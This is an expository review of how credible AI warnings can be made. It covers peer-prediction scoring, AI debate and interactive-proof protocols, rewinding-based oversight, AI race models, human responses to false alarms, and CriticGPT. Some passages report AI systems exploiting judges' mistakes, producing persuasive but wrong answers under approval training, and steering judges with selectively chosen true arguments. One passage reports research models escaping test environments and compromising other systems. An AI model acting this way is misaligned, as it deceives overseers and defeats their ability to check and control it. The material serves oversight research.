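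Penalties for false alarms can silence true warnings, because honest senders make mistakes too. When the honest sender in the example sees signs of danger, it is right only 27% of the time. If it gains 1 for a true warning and loses more than 0.37 for a false one, it does best to say nothing. Adding a penalty for misses can correct this. If F is the penalty for a false alarm and M the penalty for a miss, the sender does best to warn when the probability of danger is above F/(F + M), which is the cost rule again. If M is 50 times F, the threshold is 2%. But people can penalize only the misses they discover. If they discover only one in ten, the sender's threshold rises to 17%, and it will keep quiet about dangers with a probability between 2% and 17%.

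These calculations assume that people can recognise a false alarm, so penalties work best for claims that someone can later confirm or refute, such as a reported flaw in existing code.

### Agreement between independent sources

A second honest and independent warner would raise the probability of danger in the example from 27% to 87%, and a third would raise it to 99%. Warners are independent if, when there is no danger, a false alarm from one doesn't make a false alarm from another more likely. So it matters that two rival labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, each reported weaknesses in cryptography in December 2026.

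Copies of one model fail this condition. They share the same training and internal parameters, so evidence that misleads one will often mislead the others. If the second copy always gives the same verdict as the first, the probability of danger stays at 27%. Suppose instead that the copies are equally likely to all share one verdict or to judge independently. Two matching warnings then raise the probability to about 40%, but ten raise it to only 34%. Ten are less convincing because at least one of ten independent monitors would probably have missed a real danger, so perfect agreement suggests that the copies are repeating the same judgment.

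Models from different companies may also share errors, since they learn from much of the same public text. A receiver learns more from sources that use different evidence or methods, such as a mathematical argument and a working attack. If two sources would both gain from alarm, the second doesn't remove the suspicion that the first is biased.

### Rewarding honesty when nobody knows the truth

Economists have designed payment schemes that check one source's report against another's. Paying only for agreement would discourage honest warnings when dangers are rare. When a monitor in the example sees signs of danger, an equally good, independent monitor has only a 28% chance of seeing them too, so the first would earn more by reporting that all is clear.

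Peer prediction avoids this by treating each report as a forecast of the other monitor's report. "Danger" counts as a forecast that the other monitor has a 28% chance of reporting danger, and "clear" as a forecast of 5%. The scheme scores these forecasts with a rule that gives forecasters their highest average score when they state what they believe. If one monitor reports honestly, the other therefore does best by reporting honestly too.

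But honesty is not the only equilibrium. According to *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016), everyone may also settle on giving the same report whatever they see, and honesty typically doesn't earn the best score. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, two honest monitors in the example each get an average penalty of 0.059. If both always report "clear" and so never warn, the average penalty is only 0.003 each, and neither can lower its own by being the only one to warn.

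Kong and colleagues modified the scheme so that honesty generally pays best when there are only two possible signals. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that in a large class of schemes, honesty can never pay more than certain conspiracies to swap the labels, in which everyone says "danger" for "clear" and the reverse. The designers of these schemes don't know in advance how common each signal is. People must also turn a degree of suspicion into a yes-or-no alert. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) finds that when they do this under a scheme that pays for matching reports, they will drift towards all saying the same thing unless their threshold for raising an alert is exactly right.

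*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a 2014 experiment in which online workers played a simple peer-prediction game and quickly coordinated on untruthful reports that paid more than truthful ones. Workers with no incentive to be truthful gave more truthful reports than those playing the game.

*A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes a scoring method that asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone else will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 30% of a panel of experts answer "danger" and the panel had predicted 15%, "danger" scores well even though most of the panel disagrees, so someone with a minority view has no reason to hide it. This rewards people for saying what they believe, but their beliefs can still be wrong. The method also has uninformative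 equilibria. If everyone answers "clear" and predicts that everyone else will too, all the predictions are right and no answer is more common than predicted.

*Collective Revelation* explains that results like Prelec's assume that independent random events determine what each person believes. Copies of one model would violate that assumption. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) nevertheless uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. It scores a model by how much its answer helps other models predict a third model's answer, and presents this as a way to resist deception by strong models when supervision is weak. An error that all the models share would still score well.

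Audits could break up a false consensus, but adding peer prediction may not reduce the amount of auditing needed. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) finds that the peer-prediction schemes it examines need at least as much auditing to make honesty the best outcome for everyone as a simpler scheme that pays people based only on audit results.

### Interactive proofs

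Sometimes a checker can ask questions that a liar could not keep answering correctly. Suppose a colour-blind person has two balls that look identical to them, and a friend says the balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, randomly swaps them or leaves them as they are, then shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise can only guess, with one chance in 1,024 of being right ten times in a row. After enough correct answers, the colour-blind person is convinced that the colours differ, despite being unable to see the difference.

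In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. The rules must let an honest prover succeed when the claim is true (completeness) and leave a dishonest prover almost no chance when it is false (soundness). With such a proof, a fairly weak verifier can check answers to any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

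These classical proofs need the whole computation in exact mathematical form. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that they don't work when the computation relies on something whose inner workings nobody can write down, such as human judgment or the contents of the web. Theorists call this an oracle. Deciding whether a bug is serious enough to count as a vulnerability requires an oracle of this kind.

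Human verifiers also make mistakes. Suppose the colour-blind person has a 10% chance in each round of misremembering whether they swapped the balls. Over ten rounds, an honest friend would then have a 65% chance of seeming wrong at least once. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore states its guarantees in terms of how often a check passes a false claim and how often the human makes a mistake in carrying it out. Anyone applying the guarantees has to supply both figures for each use.

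The colour-blind person never learns which ball is which colour, and a similar method could help when evidence is too dangerous to share. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) studies whether an AI can prove a claim that depends on an oracle while hiding the supporting evidence from the verifier. A working method might let a lab prove it has found an attack without revealing how to carry it out.

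### Debate between two AIs

Debate adds a second AI to look for errors. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which AI gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors.

Suppose one AI, Alice, says how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is wrong too, and the other AI, Bob, picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and Bob again picks a part with an error. After about 20 splits, only one number is left. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime, and Alice's best strategy is to give the right total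 at the start.

With perfect play, a judge who can do only quick computations can settle any problem in PSPACE this way. Chen and colleagues note that this still holds when the computation uses an oracle. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated how little the judge has to read. Alice writes out every step of a computation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. For a circuit of a million logic gates, the judge reads about 23 bits.

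Both results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. For real AIs, Irving and colleagues rely on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test. They also note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Likewise, a debate about a warning has to end in something the judge can check, so it can't settle a forecast or a claim whose evidence stays secret.

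Bob may also know that Alice is lying but be unable to show where. For example, a quick test can show that the product of two huge primes is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and denies that any range contains one. Neither AI can tell which ranges contain a factor, so Bob has to guess and will probably lose. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in practice in early debate research.

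Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) responded by changing Bob's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob only estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and the process repeats until a human judges the final one. If Alice cannot find the flaw in her own argument, she cannot find the error in Bob's estimates either, so an argument with a hidden flaw gains her almost nothing. An honest Bob wins on average with computing effort comparable to Alice's, provided she uses only a few subclaims at each step.

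An honest Alice can also win, but only with a stable argument, one that does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The claim that most studies support a drug is stable if two-thirds of them do. An argument with 99 steps that all have to be right is not stable, and the protocol rejects it even if it is true. The paper describes this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when an AI is vouching for its own work. But when an AI is warning of a danger, rejecting a true argument causes a miss. The revised version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem that came from an incorrect definition of stability.

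Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Suppose Alice says a claim is true because two-thirds of the published papers support it. If most papers do not support it, she must have miscounted at least a quarter of her supporting papers. Bob can pick one of these supporting papers at random and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of catching an error, without knowing in advance where the errors are. If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single error would overturn her conclusion, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive and win at once.

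Each paper's reliability may rest on further subclaims. With three levels of subclaims, Bob's chance of catching a lie is at least 1 in 64 per run. Catching a liar with 95% probability would take 191 runs, each with one human judgment. If each claim had 99 subclaims at every level, checking everything would take about 970,000 judgments. Honesty is the best strategy for each AI whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, while the 2025 protocol's guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it can use only the results of human judgments, not how people reach them.

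A judge can reach the correct verdict without getting a fair picture. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can choose among accurate arguments to pursue another aim, such as hinting at something outside the question. In their model, small biases in the debater's statements barely affect its chance of winning, but the information they convey can add up over the rounds. An AI could thus win a debate about whether a flaw exists while leaving the judge with an exaggerated idea of how serious the flaw is.

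These theorems prove that good strategies exist, but developers also have to train AIs to follow them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that this is why research on overseeing stronger AIs should centre on learning.

### Checking one AI without an honest opponent

Chen and colleagues doubt that debate's assumptions are realistic, since the two AIs need equal abilities and the right incentives, and one of them has to be truthful. Their own protocols use a single AI as the prover. One kind works for robust computations, whose results stay the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. To support a false result, the AI must then give many wrong answers, and the verifier can find one by checking a random sample. If the result depends on every answer, the verifier has to check them all, and other researchers have proved that no efficient method works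 for every computation. Chen and colleagues suggest making human judgments more robust by rephrasing questions or taking the majority answer of several people.

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work such checks require by rewinding the AI, which a checker cannot do to a person. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks a different one. The AI does not remember the earlier question, so it cannot adjust its next answer to fit. In a small test that used an image classifier in place of human judgment, the verifier typically needed about 76 queries to the classifier, compared with up to 67 million for running the largest computation directly. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was below one in a trillion.

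The guarantee fails if the AI can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not rewind. The verifier must also control the machine, which a company can do with its own model but an outsider who receives the model's warning usually cannot. The computation still has to be robust, so the method suits a warning based on many separate pieces of evidence better than one based on a single long proof.

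### Two AI labs with private warning systems

Competing labs have reason to distrust each other's warnings, because a lab that frightens its rivals into slowing down may get ahead. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studies two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

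The model has two main results. First, the labs may fall into what the paper calls a hysteresis trap, in which they set their thresholds for action too high because they fear losing their place in the race, and even compelling warnings fail to bring about joint action. Second, a lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in any evidence that the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence for itself. In terms of the penalty rule, a rival that could soon check the claim is more likely to expose an exaggeration, so exaggerating is less likely to benefit the lab.

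A lab that wants its warning to persuade a rival therefore has a reason to help the rival test for the same danger, even if that means giving away some of its technical lead. The warning will be least credible to a rival that is far behind, even though that rival may have the most to learn from it.

Outsiders are often even less able to check a warning than a rival lab is. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the labs for reporting this but notes that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. Admitting an embarrassing failure is usually more credible than boasting, though the admission may also benefit a lab by making its models look powerful.

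Other models of AI races suggest that believing a warning may not be enough to slow a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a study of two firms by Fudenberg and Koh, who found that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), even a limited disaster that makes everyone take the danger more seriously does little to slow the race unless it also changes what the competitors stand to gain or lose. If each lab thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the disaster speeds up the race.

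## Experiments on people who receive unreliable alarms

Roulston and Smith had to assume how quickly people stop acting on warnings after false alarms. Psychologists have measured it by giving people an alarm that is often wrong and recording what they do. The usual starting point is Shlomo Breznitz's book *Cry Wolf* (1984), which is about how people react to a threat after an earlier one did not happen. Later experimenters have mostly used simulated control rooms, cars and weather forecasts.

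### Matching the alarm's record

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and Its Effect on Alarm Responses* (Bliss, 1993), 138 students worked on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students acted on roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The other 10% acted on nearly all alarms or nearly none. Making the alarms more urgent or the main task harder changed the response rates only modestly. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) report the same three percentages of true alarms and the same split among participants, probably from the same data.

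Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true and a person acts on a random 75% of them, they choose correctly 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of the time. If they acted on every alarm, they would be right 75% of the time. Matching is never the best choice under the cost rule when all alarms look alike, because the average alarm is either worth acting on or not. People who match may act on some alarms as a compromise because they are reluctant to dismiss alarms altogether.

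### Four experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested what happens when people can check an alarm before acting on it. The 256 students in the experiment played operators in a chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a quality control station, where an automatic system showed a green light for a good container and a red light for a bad one. Students had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they could earn points on a second task, working out how much of each chemical to order. A correct decision about a container earned two points and a wrong one lost two, whether the student had passed a bad container or sent back a good one.

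The detector had the same detection rate (80%) and false alarm rate (40%) as the one in Wiczorek and Manzey's 2010 paper, and again only the share of bad containers varied. Each student got one of five versions, in which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were true. Everyone first made 100 practice decisions, with a buzzer after each mistake, and then saw a table of how often the alarm was right and wrong.

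| Experiment | Students | Could they check an alarm? | Other tasks | Usual response when 10% of alarms were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | No | 1 | Ignored it |
| 2 | 80 | Yes, in about 8 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | Yes, in about 14 seconds | 1 | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | Yes | 2 | Ignored it |

In the first experiment, students acted on about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and on almost all of them when 70% or 90% were. The averages at the lower true-alarm rates resemble probability matching, but individual students behaved very differently. Of the 35 students for whom half or fewer of the alarms were true, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 acted on some and not others, and three acted on nearly all.

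Ignoring the alarms made sense for these students. Because the penalties were equal, responding was worthwhile only if more than 50% of alarms were true, and ignoring alarms left more time for the other task. The point at which people give up also varies. In an earlier experiment by Getty and colleagues (1995), cited by Manzey and colleagues, people still responded quickly when 39% of alarms were true and slowed down only when 25% were.

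Wiczorek and Manzey, whose 2010 paper appears to describe the same 56 students, also asked them how much they trusted the alarm. The students' estimates of what share of its alarms were true predicted how often they acted on it, and their trust ratings did not explain the link. Trust was lowest when half the alarms were true, perhaps because that alarm was the hardest to predict. So people may ignore an alarm simply because they have worked out that it is usually wrong.

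In the second experiment, students could open a menu to see data that always showed whether the container was bad. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't work on the other task. Students now checked most alarms unless 90% of them were true. Even among the 32 students for whom only 10% or 30% were true, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms and only two ignored more than half. Students with the 10% alarm made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 87% for those with the 90% alarm, who often obeyed it without checking. Students tolerated a 10% risk of unnecessary rework but not a 10% risk of letting a bad container through, although both mistakes lost the same number of points.

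This checking took time. Where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students completed about 61 chemical orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

In the third experiment, checking an alarm took nearly twice as long, but students checked only slightly less often. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of the alarms. In the fourth experiment, students were busier because they had an additional, third task. When only 10% of alarms were true, students now ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students in that group ignored more than 90%. Students still checked most alarms when 30% or 50% were true. A heavy workload therefore brought back some of the cry-wolf effect, even though students could still check the alarms.

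### Why the missing check matters so much

Someone who gets an unverifiable warning is much like the students in the first experiment. When 10% of alarms were true, those students' most accurate strategy was to ignore every alarm, which would make them right 90% of the time on average but miss every fault the detector had found. Students who could check were right 98% of the time with the same detector. For half the alarms to be true, the detector's false alarm rate would have had to fall from 40% to about 4%. If an AI can give people a quick, reliable way to check its warnings, they may therefore keep paying attention even when so many warnings are false that they would otherwise ignore them.

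The change was very large, but the comparison is between separate experiments, so the groups could have differed in other ways. Manzey and colleagues also cite a review by Bliss (2003) that found a similar difference. In studies where people could check the alarms, at most 12% used an all-or-none strategy, compared with up to 52% in studies where they couldn't.

The checks in these experiments were also unusually quick and reliable, taking seconds and never giving a wrong answer. A software maintainer may need hours to test a reported flaw and still not know whether it matters. Manzey and colleagues leave open how much uncertainty a check has to remove before people stop ignoring alarms. The fourth experiment suggests that a check may not help much if the receiver is already overloaded, as curl's maintainers nearly were.

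When operators cannot check an alarm, Manzey and colleagues recommend taking the decision away from them. If more than half the alarms are true, people will obey nearly all of them anyway, so a machine might as well respond automatically. If fewer are true but a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, operators should be required to respond every time, as airline pilots are with collision-avoidance alarms. Under either policy, humans would oversee an AI's warnings mainly by choosing the rule and deciding when to change it.

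### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

The psychologist Joachim Meyer divided people's dependence on an alarm into compliance, which is acting when it sounds, and reliance, which is doing nothing when it is silent. He argued that false alarms mainly weaken compliance and misses mainly weaken reliance.

The chemical plant experiments broadly support this. In the first experiment, students rarely intervened after a green light, however many false alarms they had received, except in the group for whom only 41% of green lights were correct. Two of the ten students in that group treated almost every green light as an alarm. When students could check, they were much more sensitive to misses. If 98% of green lights were correct, they checked almost none of them, but at 93% they checked about 40%.

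Those students knew how often the system missed a fault. Users of an AI monitor often lack that information, so they may keep relying on its silence long after they should have started checking. Manzey and colleagues also cite other experiments in which false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, so an AI that sends too many alerts may lose credibility when it reports that all is well.

### False alarms that people can understand

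Drivers can often see why a collision warning went off, even when they didn't need it. Lees and Lee (2007), in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared unneeded warnings that had a visible cause with ones that seemed random. They put 64 drivers aged 20 to 35 in a simulator for about 27 minutes. One group got no warnings and another got only accurate ones. The other two groups each got 17 warnings, of which five signalled real danger. In one group, the 12 unneeded warnings came with visible events, such as a car edging into the lane at a junction and stopping. In the other, they came 100 metres before or after such events, with no apparent cause.

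Drivers braked after 82% of the understandable false alarms and 35% of the random ones. Part of this gap comes from the events themselves, since drivers without any warnings also braked for them. But later, when the danger was real, drivers who had received understandable false alarms braked more often than any other group, including those whose warnings had all been accurate. Those who had received random false alarms slowed down less and swerved more. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.8 after understandable false alarms, 3.3 with accurate warnings and 2.5 after random false alarms. The groups did not differ significantly in a final, very sudden emergency.

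Two alarms with the same precision can therefore have opposite effects on later behaviour. An AI could tell people what set off each alert, so that they can see why a false one was reasonable. However, the drivers could see the road for themselves. If people can't follow the AI's evidence, even a well-founded false alarm may seem random. A plausible explanation could also lead people to trust the AI more than its record justifies.

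Unreliable warnings can still be useful. In one experiment, the half of the drivers who also had a distracting task on a touch screen took their foot off the accelerator sooner with any of three warning systems, including a random one, than with none. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) describes earlier findings as mixed, with false alarms reducing responses in many studies but imperfect warnings still speeding up braking in some simulators. In one of the paper's own experiments, 46 young drivers watched dashcam clips and had to spot the hazard. Beeps helped them respond faster whether they came half a second before the hazard appeared or a tenth of a second after. Every clip contained a hazard, so the result shows that drivers can tolerate bad timing, but not whether they can tolerate false alarms.

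### Stating how likely the danger is

A graded alarm uses several levels, instead of a single signal, to show how likely a problem is. Manzey and colleagues cite work by Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) in which graded alarms significantly improved decisions when people had no other information.

Grading alarms can help the receiver without improving the detector, because it passes on information that a single red light leaves out. Suppose 18% of the containers checked by the chemical plant detector are bad, so about 30% of its alarms are true. The system could label an alarm "likely" if its score is above a level that only 5% of good containers reach, and "possible" otherwise. About 56% of the "likely" alarms would then be true, compared with 24% of the "possible" ones. Someone who acts only on alarms that are more likely true than false would ignore every ungraded alarm. With grading, they would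 act on the fifth of alarms labeled "likely" and deal with 36% of the faults the detector had found.

Weather researchers have tested exact probabilities. For *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had 354 students decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000 and not salting on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of frost was above 20%. Some of the students received advice from a computer, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salting.

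Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that students trusted and followed advice less, and made worse decisions, when 38 of 56 recommendations to salt roads were false alarms (68%) than when 29 of 45 were (64%). The effect was moderate, as was the difference in false alarm rates. LeClerc and Joslyn found that a slightly lower false alarm rate made no significant difference to compliance or decision quality, and that a very low one made decisions worse. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast improved both compliance and decision quality. This favours stating the probability over Roulston and Smith's remedy of raising the threshold for warnings, at least for routine, repeated decisions.

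*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from a game with the same structure. Probabilities were better than flat recommendations at getting people to take precautions, because the recommendations' false certainty made them more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect. Forecasts that gave both a probability and a recommendation had most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the risk figures led to the recommendation did not make up for omitting the figures.

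A larger experiment found a smaller cry-wolf effect. Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2023), in *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, recruited 2,000 UK residents online. In each of ten rounds, representing seasons, participants had 500 points and would lose them all if extreme weather occurred, unless they had bought protection. They saw a forecast probability, with a warning if it was 60% or more, and stated the most they would pay for protection. One group got accurate forecasts. Another got forecasts that often overstated risks of 15% to 40% as 60% to 85%, so 48% of its first nine seasons had false alarms, compared with 13% in the accurate group.

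In the tenth round everyone got an accurate forecast. After a warning, people with a history of false alarms offered 305 points on average, about 8% less than the accurate group's 330. A third group, whose forecasts had often missed extreme seasons, offered more than the accurate group both with a warning (349 points against 330) and without one (202 against 170). Misses had therefore made people more cautious even when the system warned them, which doesn't fit a strict separation between compliance and reliance.

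Hembach-Stunden and colleagues found that the stated probability affected people's offers much more than the forecaster's record did. This is encouraging for an honest sender, but people in the false alarm group still paid attention to probabilities from a source that had repeatedly exaggerated the risk. People could therefore keep believing an AI for some time without good reason if it states precise but badly calibrated probabilities.

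### Rare targets and planted test cases

People who review an AI's work also have to find problems that triggered no alarm. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. A baggage screener who has seen hundreds of harmless bags comes to expect the next one to be harmless too. Airports counter this by inserting pictures of weapons into some X-ray images, so that screeners see targets more often and supervisors can measure how many they catch.

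Planted cases also help when bad cases are rare, because random audits then usually find none. If one case in 1,000 is bad, an auditor has to examine about 50,000 cases to find 50 bad ones. With planted cases, the auditor already knows which 50 are bad. If a reviewer catches 40 of them, the true detection rate for cases of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The estimate applies to real problems only if they are about as hard to spot as the planted ones.

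*Monitoring Human Dependence on AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar test for people who use AI advice. An organisation secretly adds mistakes to the advice and checks whether users reject it, much as companies send their own staff fake scam emails. In one example, a language model is instructed to mislead the user and gives a wrong answer to a medical question it would normally get right. Users who miss the mistake get a warning, then training if they keep missing mistakes.

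An error planted during a drill could harm a patient if nobody stops it in time, so investigators must be able to end the drill and correct any damage. Drills may also make staff anxious or teach them to reject good advice. For nuclear command, Hunter and colleagues would run drills only in a training setting separate from live operations. The paper is a proposal without experimental results, so it doesn't establish that drills improve judgment.

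Drills would also have limited use for unverifiable warnings. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem the person would have solved better alone. Someone who can't assess a warning at all could pass a drill only by luck or by rejecting everything. A drill can still show whether people notice the errors they are capable of detecting and ask for help with the rest.

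### Limits of the laboratory

Most of these experiments used students in short sessions, about 27 minutes for the simulated drive and ten for the online experiment. In the simulated chemical plant, students could earn a bonus of at most €8 or €15, and they responded to an alarm with a click. Manzey and colleagues note that this ease of responding may have made people more willing to obey than they would be at work, where a response usually takes effort. The equal penalties for misses and false alarms may have had the opposite effect, by making it reasonable to ignore alarms that must not be ignored in a real plant. Professionals may also behave differently, and a study of air traffic controllers found little cry-wolf effect.

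The alarms were also far more precise than many real ones. The worst alarm in the chemical plant experiment was right one time in ten. At the organisation that Ndichu and colleagues describe, about one security alert in 10,000 was linked to a real attack. None of these experiments shows whether people would check any alarms that were so rarely right, even if checking took only eight seconds.

The participants also soon learned whether the warnings were right. The road-salting students saw the night's temperature, the online participants saw how each season turned out, and the chemical plant students heard a buzzer after every mistake in practice. Even in the first chemical plant experiment, where nobody could check an individual alarm, everyone knew exactly what share of the alarms was true. Someone who gets an AI's warning about a new kind of danger may not know how often such warnings are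 true, and may not learn for years whether this one was.

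## Experiments on AI explanations, critiques and debates

In the chemical plant experiments, students kept paying attention to an alarm that was usually wrong because they could check it in seconds. When an AI finds a problem that people couldn't have found themselves, they often have no such check. The AI can still give reasons, and a second AI can look for faults in them. Many experiments have tested whether such reasons help people tell right answers from wrong ones, and the results depend heavily on what people can do with the reasons.

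### Explanations that people can check

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, tabulated 29 tests in which an AI gave people advice and explained it. They asked whether people with the AI's help did better than either the people or the AI alone. In 21 tests they didn't. In three of the other eight, they also did better when the AI gave only its answer and its confidence, so the explanations may have added nothing. Fok and Weld credit the explanations for the improvement in the remaining five, the only tests where people could use them to verify the answer.

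Most of the failed explanations listed the facts that had most influenced the AI. A program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend might list age and earlier arrests. The list describes how the program works, but a reader still can't tell whether this prediction is right. Readers may trust the prediction more if the list matches what they already believe, and if it doesn't, they may find it easier to explain the difference away than to reject the prediction.

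A maze is different because a person can check the AI's explanation in seconds. If the AI says only that the maze has a way out, they have to trust it or solve the maze themselves, but if it draws the path, they can follow it. Suppose the AI's path is correct for 70% of mazes and the person alone is right about 80% of the time. Someone who checks every path and solves only the mazes where the AI's path fails would be right about 94% of the time (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), provided those mazes are no harder for people than the rest. But a path that runs into a wall doesn't show that the maze has no way out, just as a failed attack doesn't show that a program is secure.

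Medical experiments fit Fok and Weld's theory, although they proposed it to explain results they already knew and decided for themselves which explanations allowed verification. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI's prediction, and then with a map of the image regions behind the prediction. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the map, but the second gain was not statistically significant. In a 2023 trial published in JAMA, Jabbour and colleagues found that explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model.

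### Training a model to find bugs

A critique points to a specific fault, so the receiver at least knows where to look. OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to criticise computer code written by ChatGPT (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Paid contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. To keep the bugs subtle, they tested them on an existing critic model and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a second model to predict these rankings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the second model scored highly.

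The critics were trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training a chatbot on people's ratings. People rating a critique of ordinary code may not know whether an obscure complaint is right, or notice what the critique left out. Planting bugs in the code addressed this weakness, because someone who planted a bug knows that it is there. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

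CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent 50 minutes on each piece of code. They came from the pool of contractors who helped train ChatGPT, so the best human reviewers might have done better. Raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs and 63% of the time on ChatGPT's own errors.

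CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems far more often than people did. Critiques that listed more problems were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false one. The length of the list therefore acted like an alarm threshold, trading misses against false alarms. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a system that searched through 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code and picked the one with the highest predicted rating plus a bonus for each problem listed. A larger bonus produced longer lists, with more real bugs and more false ones. The researchers did not know which setting would be best for training.

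Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's critique often deleted its comments and less often added their own. Reviewers working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that didn't exist. This fits Fok and Weld's theory, because a reviewer can often tell whether a complaint is right by looking at the line it refers to.

By late 2026, AI critics could search more code, but they still reported many trivial problems. CriticGPT read short snippets, whereas curl's scanner searched a whole project, and both had this flaw. Critics are also used to advise another AI instead of a person. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), a weak model scores a stronger model's answers after seeing a critic's argument, and the scores are used as the reward in training.

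### Training on approval

If people approve of wrong answers that look right, training a model on their approval rewards it for producing such answers. Wen and colleagues (2024) found that this kind of training can make a model's wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators. An AI trained on how often people accept its alerts could likewise learn to write persuasive alerts instead of true ones. CriticGPT's training was partly protected against this because the raters knew about at least one real bug.

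OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second raters marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. The critiques may have revealed real faults that people overlook, or they may have persuaded some raters to see faults that weren't there. It is hard to tell which, because these answers had no planted errors to check the critiques against.

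Later experiments replaced the human judge with an AI and had the same problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of them. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models to debate mathematics before a weaker AI judge, which improved accuracy but also taught the debaters to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues (2026) found that debate training produced less of this exploitation than standard training on an AI's feedback.

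### What evaluators add to the AI's answer

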